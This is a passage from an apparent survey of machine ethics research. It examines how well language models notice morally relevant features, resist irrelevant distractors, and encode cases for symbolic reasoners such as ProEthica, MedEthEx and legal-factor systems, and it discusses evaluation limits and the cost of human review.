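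An overlapping team had already run the kind of experiment the survey calls for. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, gave six language models 12 cases from published research. The models had to list the morally relevant features, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and identify what further information would help. Members of the public answered the same questions, and the team kept the best human response to each case. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the human respondents on any of the five tasks.

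For a second experiment, the team used 12 new cases from an unpublished collection. GPT-4o edited them to remove morally loaded language and hide the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, and a moral philosopher picked the final set. This time 586 people made the comparisons. The table shows the results for identifying relevant features. Each score β is relative to the human answers, and a model with score β should beat a human answer with probability 1 / (1 + e<sup>-β</sup>), shown in brackets.

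| Model | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.33 (58%) | No significant difference |
| o1 | +0.24 (56%) | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.17 (54%) | -0.14 (47%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.14 (53%) | -0.35 (41%) |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | -0.21 (45%) |

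Four models beat the human answers on the published cases, but none did on the new cases, and three were worse. The models struggled mostly with finding and weighing features, which the old prototypes had left to a person. Once they had a list of features, the models gave reasons and drew conclusions about as well as people did.

The experiments do not isolate the effect of irrelevant detail. The new cases also lacked the loaded words that reveal the answer, and they were unfamiliar, whereas the published ones may have been in the models' training data. Different people wrote and judged the human answers. GPT-4o had edited the new stories, which might have helped it interpret them. The differences are also modest, since even the weakest model would win about two in five comparisons against a hand-picked human answer. Professional philosophers did no better than the public, so the test may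 not have detected skill well.

### Distraction and stability

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) compared how language models answered moral questions with and without a short, emotional but irrelevant story beforehand, such as one about a foul smell or a pleasant picnic. In clear-cut cases, like a choice between helping and ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories made a small Llama model over 30 per cent less likely on average to choose the action that follows the moral rule.

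Much of that fall was unrelated to unpleasantness, since every kind of story, including pleasant ones, made this model's choices worse. Across the models, unpleasant stories did at most a little over 10 per cent more damage than neutral ones. Three of the four models were also small, with three or four billion parameters. The fourth, GPT-4.1, was much steadier. It showed no significant shift when judging other people's everyday actions or the conflicts from Reddit, though unpleasant stories affected its own choices in the clear-cut cases.

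A newer test by an overlapping group, reported in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026), gives a more optimistic picture. The team generated 1,000 cases and added distracting stories, irrelevant details or unrelated chat histories. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, listed the morally relevant features with and without the additions. The team then measured how similar in meaning each pair of lists was, rather than asking people to grade them. Each model's average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. The additions therefore had not changed the lists' general content, although they often changed how many features a model listed.

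Kilov and colleagues point out that such stability is necessary for moral sensitivity but not sufficient. A model that listed "harm, fairness and honesty" for every case would be perfectly stable but useless. The score can also stay high when a single feature is lost. Suppose seven of a model's eight features closely match the other list, at 0.85, and the eighth scores only about 0.61, which is typical of unrelated cases. The average is still 0.82, well within the range the team reports, even if the eighth feature is the most important difference between the lists, such as the danger that a patient's infection poses to others.

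The 2026 cases were probably also easier because the team rejected drafts with too little moral vocabulary and preferred those that expressed their moral theme most clearly, whereas the 2025 cases had loaded words removed. The newer models may be better at finding features, but the two tests can't show it, because they used different cases and people judged the quality of the lists only in the 2025 experiment.

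Researchers have begun to test models' moral sensitivity, but they have not shown that the problem is solved. There is fairly good evidence that strong models can ignore a page of irrelevant text. There is much less on whether they would notice a moral problem in a day's worth of messages or video without being told there is one, and little on whether they would ask for a fact that the text leaves out. For example, a model may reason well about the autonomy of a man who refuses an antibiotic for a lung infection, but if the story doesn't mention contagion, the model has to ask, unprompted, who shares his room.

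## Language models as encoders of cases

A language model can also take on the smaller task of encoding a case, leaving the judgment to a program whose reasoning people can inspect. SMILE tried to do this encoding for trade secret disputes. If the labour of coding cases by hand kept the older programs small, automating that work should let similar programs take in many more cases, and more kinds of case.

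Encoding a case involves three tasks, and a model that does one well may do another badly. The first is finding the facts that bear on the scheme's features, which in MedEthEx are autonomy, harm and benefit. The second is noticing relevant facts that the scheme has no place for. When a man refuses an antibiotic for a lung infection, for example, other people could catch it. The third is setting intensities, such as deciding whether pressure from his family makes the refusal less than fully autonomous.

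### ProEthica's nine components

Christopher Rauch and Rosina Weber built ProEthica at Drexel University. It works on opinions of the engineers' Board of Ethical Review, the same source that people encoded by hand for SIROCCO. *ProEthica* (Rauch and Weber, 2026) builds on McLaren's idea of defining a principle through the cases in which the board applied it, but a language model reads each opinion and writes the structured description, which a person then reviews.

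The description has nine components. A professional's roles generate principles, which specify concrete obligations. States record the circumstances, and resources record the available knowledge. Events lead to actions. Capabilities define what the professional is able to do, and constraints limit what is permitted.

An ontology, a fixed vocabulary of defined types and relations, keeps the model to these components. The model uses the definitions to extract entries, and the program checks the entries against them. This should stop the model from filing a duty under "roles", or from describing the same kind of thing differently in two cases, which was a constant risk when several people encoded cases for SIROCCO. But the program cannot use the ontology to check whether an entry is true, so it would accept "Client requests AI design" as a well-formed event even if the client had requested nothing.

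### Case 24-2, from text to structure

Rauch and Weber illustrate the process with the board's Case 24-2, on the use of artificial intelligence in engineering practice. The model processes the text in three passes, each building on the results of the one before.

| Pass | Component | Entries | Published example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Context | Roles | 4 | Engineer |
| | States | 16 | The engineer lacks competence in AI |
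| | Resources | 29 | A provision of the engineers' code |
| 2. Norms | Principles | 18 | Public safety is paramount |
| | Obligations | 18 | Verify designs that AI generates |
| | Constraints | 18 | Cannot certify work beyond one's competence |
| | Capabilities | 20 | Can hire specialists |
| 3. Time | Events | 3 | The client requests an AI design |
| | Actions | 7 | Uses AI without verification |

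These counts add up to 133 entries, although the paper gives the total as 134. The third pass also produces six causal chains and 12 time relations, such as the request coming before the engineer's decision. The user reviews each pass, and in this example changed five definitions, approved three new classes of entry and adjusted one causal chain.

The program then analyses the completed description and finds two tensions between principles, such as efficiency against competence, and two conflicts between obligations, such as delivering on time and validating the work. It lists six actions taken and five alternatives, including hiring a specialist and declining the project. Truth-Teller's encoders had to think of such alternatives themselves, and they listed none for Terry. Finally, the program builds a timeline, identifies the decision points and compares the case with 23 similar precedents.

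This description is much fuller than anyone would have wanted to write by hand. But the text of Case 24-2 contains the board's analysis and conclusions as well as the facts. One of the causal chains runs from the engineer's lack of competence to a violated obligation, which is nearly a verdict. When a model extracts that chain from a decided case, it may only be restating what the board wrote. An engineer with a current problem has no such analysis to supply, and Rauch and Weber leave an interface for user-written scenarios to future work.

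### Two evaluations

Rauch's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation*, reports two studies of ProEthica. The first compares how well ProEthica and another method find the precedents that the board cited. Both use embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. The other method embeds whole sections of each opinion, while ProEthica embeds the entries for each component separately, so its user can see that two cases share an obligation even though the engineers in them had different roles. ProEthica found the cited precedents at a higher rate.

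*Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction* (Rauch and Weber, 2027) reports a test of the same kind on 119 board cases. The program recovered cited precedents at 3 to 8 times the rate of random selection, again doing better than section embeddings. The share of precedents a user would see depends on how many cases the program returns. If it returned ten of the other 118 cases, random selection would find about 8 per cent of the cited precedents, so the program would find between 25 and 68 per cent.

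That is good evidence that the extracted components contain useful information. It's weaker evidence that they would work on a new problem, because an opinion usually discusses the precedents it cites. Entries extracted from that discussion could resemble the precedent partly because the board described it there. This would probably help section embeddings somewhat too, so the comparison between the two methods is more informative than the comparison with chance.

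In the dissertation's second study, evaluators with engineering training judged each of the program's five analytical views helpful for analysing a case. Helpfulness matters in a tool meant for committees, since MYCIN's history shows that accurate advice is not enough to get a system used. But a well-arranged page can be helpful even if it omits an obligation or gets a cause wrong.

Both studies check the encoding only through its effects. The most direct test would compare the model's entries with those of human encoders. In *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis*, Rauch (2025) wrote that such a comparison, with expert annotations as the baseline, was still in preparation. The 2026 paper that works through Case 24-2 does not report how often the extracted entries are correct.

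### Filling in a known scheme

In law, Gray, Savelka and colleagues (2024) measured this task more directly. In *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors*, they studied American court opinions on whether a police officer who stopped a driver had reasonable suspicion of drug trafficking. Lawyers and law students had already listed factors for these cases, such as the driver's refusal to consent to a search, and an expert had recorded which factors each opinion contained. The team gave two language models the same list, with guidelines written for human annotators, and then tried to predict each court's decision from the factors alone.

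The table shows how well two standard statistical methods predicted the decisions. The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for random guessing. It's a better measure than accuracy here. The courts found suspicion in 71 per cent of the cases, so a program that always predicted suspicion would be 71 per cent accurate but score 0.

| Who assigned the factors | Elastic net | Random forest |
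|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.41 |

This is nearly the experiment that Brüninghaus and Ashley ran with SMILE and IBP, but the result with Llama 3 is much better. Replacing the expert lowered the score by only about 0.05. With GPT-4o the drop was about 0.25, although it had the same opinions, list and guidelines. So a cheap encoder can be nearly as good as an expert, but developers can't assume that any capable model will do. The test is also small. The team set aside a fifth of its sample of 174 cases, or about 35, and courts probably found no suspicion in only about ten of those.

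Two encoders could disagree about many factors and still predict equally well, so predictive accuracy doesn't measure agreement. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, measure agreement directly for all 26 of CATO's trade secret factors. A person checked 220 short passages without seeing the models' labels and agreed with those labels on 217, or 98.6 per cent.

However, the passages were easy. One language model wrote each passage, two to four sentences long, to express a particular factor, whereas real cases often contain several. A second model labelled the passages independently, a third settled disagreements, and the team discarded any passage whose intended factor the models did not confirm. A classifier that only counted words and pairs of words could also separate the passages almost perfectly, so high agreement here need not mean that a model can recognise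 a factor in unfamiliar wording.

CATO draws some fine distinctions between factors. One factor applies if a rival could have learned the secret by taking the product apart, and another applies only if the rival actually did so. A reader may have to read three pages of a court's opinion about what the rival's engineers knew to tell which factor applies.

Models are very good at extracting an entry that the text already names. In *Canary in the Mine*, Mackenzie, Kesavan and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract from 387 disciplinary rulings the articles of the professional code that Quebec engineers had violated. In the 77 rulings that the team checked by hand, the method missed no article, and about 92 per cent of those it listed were right. Most of the mistakes came from suspended proceedings and from charges repeated at sentencing. This work is useful but clerical, because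 the disciplinary council had already decided which article each engineer broke.

### Noticing what the scheme lacks

Gray and colleagues also tested whether models could come up with the factors themselves. They gave GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 the courts' reasoning from 50 opinions, ten at a time, along with a definition of a factor and one example from trade secret law. The models returned rough factors, which either a person or a model then merged and refined. The person had never worked on this area of law and read three drug trafficking cases and a set of guidelines before he started.

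His list was surprisingly good. When Llama 3 used it to assign factors, one statistical method scored 0.56, compared with 0.52 for the experts' list, and the other scored 0.46, compared with 0.61. Researchers in this field normally read hundreds of cases to produce such a list, so this approach could save them a lot of reading. When models also did the refining, no score rose above 0.36. Llama's refined list included factors as vague as "unusual behavior" and had no match for eight of the experts' factors.

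One of Llama's suggestions, the use of disguise or deception, was new to the researchers. They traced it to a Pennsylvania case in which police found two boxes in Christmas wrapping on the back seat of a car, and a trooper explained that smugglers often wrap drugs this way around the holidays. The researchers thought the suggestion could reasonably count as a new factor, or at least as a refinement of "suspicious luggage".

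The lists also contained factors that a lawyer would reject. Every list, including the one the person refined, treated an officer's training and experience as a factor. Court opinions mention it constantly, but it affects whether to believe the officer and cannot count against the driver.

So a model can propose a missing feature, but someone who knows the domain has to separate the good proposals from the bad. The Christmas paper was also not an especially hard test, because the opinion explained why the wrapping mattered. Noticing something that nobody has pointed out is harder, and the research on moral sensitivity gives less reason for confidence that models can do it.

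ProEthica allows this kind of discovery within limits. The user who reviewed Case 24-2 approved three classes of entry that the ontology did not yet contain, but every new class has to belong to one of the nine components. *IREA* (2026) describes a more restrictive scheme that reduces each story to a situation and a behaviour before searching for the moral norms that apply. The method retrieved norms better than existing methods on two data sets, but the paper lists the scheme's expressiveness among its limitations. A model may read that a patient's infection is contagious and have nowhere to record it, so two different cases can still receive the same encoding even if the model reads both perfectly.

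Adding a feature now takes much less work because a language model can reread a thousand stored cases overnight. The reduction in work is smaller if a person must then check a thousand new entries.

### Learned encoders and symbolic rules

The idea of using a language system to translate text for a logical reasoner is older than current language models. *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) proposed a customer service chatbot that learns ethical rules from cases. A trainer types in a customer's question and a reply, and says whether the reply is ethical. The system converts the sentences to logic, then uses inductive logic programming, as MedEthEx did, to find a rule.

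In the first example, the reply claims without evidence that a product is a healthy way to lose weight, and the trainer marks the reply as unethical. The system's first rule condemns every reply. The second example is an acceptable reply supported by evidence, so the system narrows the rule to replies without evidence. From later examples, the system adds a rule against spreading false beliefs.

The rules are easy to read, and the system revises them one case at a time. But Dyoub and colleagues fixed in advance the three properties that a rule could mention: lack of evidence, spreading a false belief and exploiting emotions. They also relied on other tools to convert sentences. Converting "this is a healthy way to lose weight" cannot reveal that the evidence is missing, because the sentence doesn't mention evidence, so someone has to find that out separately. The preliminary experiment used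 a small set of examples, and the team had not yet tried the chatbot in a real conversation.

*Machina Pauliana* (2026) divides the work similarly in Dutch insolvency law. The actio pauliana is a legal action that can undo transactions by which a debtor harmed his creditors, such as a baker giving his van to his brother a few months before going bankrupt. A language model extracts eight inputs from a description of the case. Three are yes-or-no answers on whether there was a legal act, whether the debtor performed it and whether he got nothing in return. Another three are written explanations of those answers, and the last two are the dates of the act and the bankruptcy.

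These inputs suit a symbolic program because a date is either right or wrong and a lawyer can compare each answer with its explanation. But the system also has three routines in which a language model compares the case with past judgments on a particular legal term. So the model both encodes the case and contributes to the open-textured part of the reasoning, where fixed rules help least.

The developers also had to handle facts missing from the judgments. Higher courts often rely on a lower court's findings of fact without restating them, so the program retrieves the earlier decisions too.

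### Setting an intensity

All these results concern whether something is present, such as a role, a factor, a violated article or a gift. They provide little evidence of whether a model could reliably set MedEthEx's duty scores. The networks trained on ETHICS did score pleasantness, but some of the scores were absurd.

A test of this task should measure more than how often a model's scores match an ethicist's, because some mistakes matter far more than others. MedEthEx's rule makes it easy to work out which ones. The table compares every pair of its 18 possible cases that differ in only one respect, and shows how often the advice changes.

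| What the encoder must tell apart | Pairs of cases | Pairs where the advice changes |
|---|---|---|
| A fully autonomous refusal from one that is less so | 9 | 7 |
| No harm from some harm | 6 | 2 |
| Some harm from severe harm | 6 | 0 |
| No benefit from some benefit | 6 | 0 |
| Some benefit from great benefit | 6 | 1 |

A simple count of matching scores can rank two models equal even when one leads to more wrong advice. Suppose each model makes ten mistakes in encoding a hundred patients. The first confuses some harm with severe harm, and all its patients still get the right advice. The second misjudges autonomy, and if the ten affected patients are spread evenly over the possible cases, seven or eight of them get the wrong advice.

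How much a distinction matters also depends on the program that uses it. EthEl applies the same rule to scores that change over time. If a missed dose could do considerable harm within eight hours, entering "some harm" instead of "considerable harm" would halve the rate of change and delay the reminder from two hours to four. An encoder that is safe for one program could therefore be dangerous for another with the same duties and rule.

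Autonomy is also the hardest of the three scores to extract from a text. The medical literature describes a drug's benefits, but a model can judge whether a patient is refusing treatment freely only from what someone has written about him. A person who writes "he seems calm and understands the risks" has already made much of that judgment.

### Errors that a valid inference hides

A symbolic reasoner guarantees that its conclusion follows from the entries it receives. If the baker sold his van to his brother for half its value and the model recorded the sale as a gift, every later step could be correct and the conclusion still wrong. The program would also print a clear justification, which may make the mistake more convincing than Delphi's visibly odd answers.

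Longer descriptions have more places for such errors. If each of ProEthica's entries were as reliable as the labels that Zhang and Ashley checked, a case with 133 entries would contain about two mistakes. The rate could be higher, since assigning an entry such as "lacks competence" takes more judgement than labelling a passage written to express a single factor. Retrieval can tolerate a few such mistakes, as with SIROCCO, but a rule like MedEthEx's can't.

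Omissions are harder to catch than false entries. A reviewer who sees the entry "the client requests an AI design" can check the opinion for that request, and ProEthica helps by recording where each entry came from. To find a missing obligation, she has to read the whole opinion with her own list of obligations in mind.

Even formal evaluations can miss omissions. In *Ethics by Configuration* (2026), two language models classified sections of the instruction files that developers write for coding agents by which of eight ethical principles they concerned. People then checked a sample of the principles that at least one model had assigned. The resulting recall figure, the share of relevant principles that the models found, leaves out relevant principles that both models missed. A second model is a useful check only where the two make different mistakes.

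### What review costs

If a reviewer spent half a minute on each of the 133 entries and 18 relations in Case 24-2, the case would take her about 75 minutes. At that rate, the board's 650 or so opinions would take about 820 hours, or five months of full-time work, which a single grant could fund. The reviewer needs less training than an encoder did, because she corrects entries in ordinary English instead of writing notation from scratch.

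Some uses need far less checking. Mackenzie and colleagues checked 77 of their 387 rulings, which they calculated was enough to estimate the accuracy to within six percentage points. That is sensible for a survey of engineers' misconduct, since a few wrong articles among hundreds hardly change the pattern. But checking a sample can't locate the errors in the other 310 rulings, so they remain uncorrected even if their number can be estimated.

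The vocabulary needs review as well. Rauch describes the human role in ProEthica as governing the vocabulary that all the cases share. A badly chosen class would affect every later case that used it. Someone must also extend or replace the vocabulary for each new profession. ProEthica keeps the engineering content separate from the extraction process, which should make this easier. Rauch and Weber plan versions for medical and legal ethics, but they have no agreed list of moral concepts to draw on. *ApplE* (2025), which presents an ontology of applied ethics, warns that an accurate taxonomy of ethical principles would be hard to provide, partly because people value principles differently.

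Advice on a current case takes the most work to review, because one patient's treatment depends on one entry, and an average error rate doesn't show whether that entry is correct. A model could read the patient's notes and fill in all six of MedEthEx's scores in a second. The doctor would still have to check the score for autonomy by answering much the same questions that MedEthEx's users answered in 2006.
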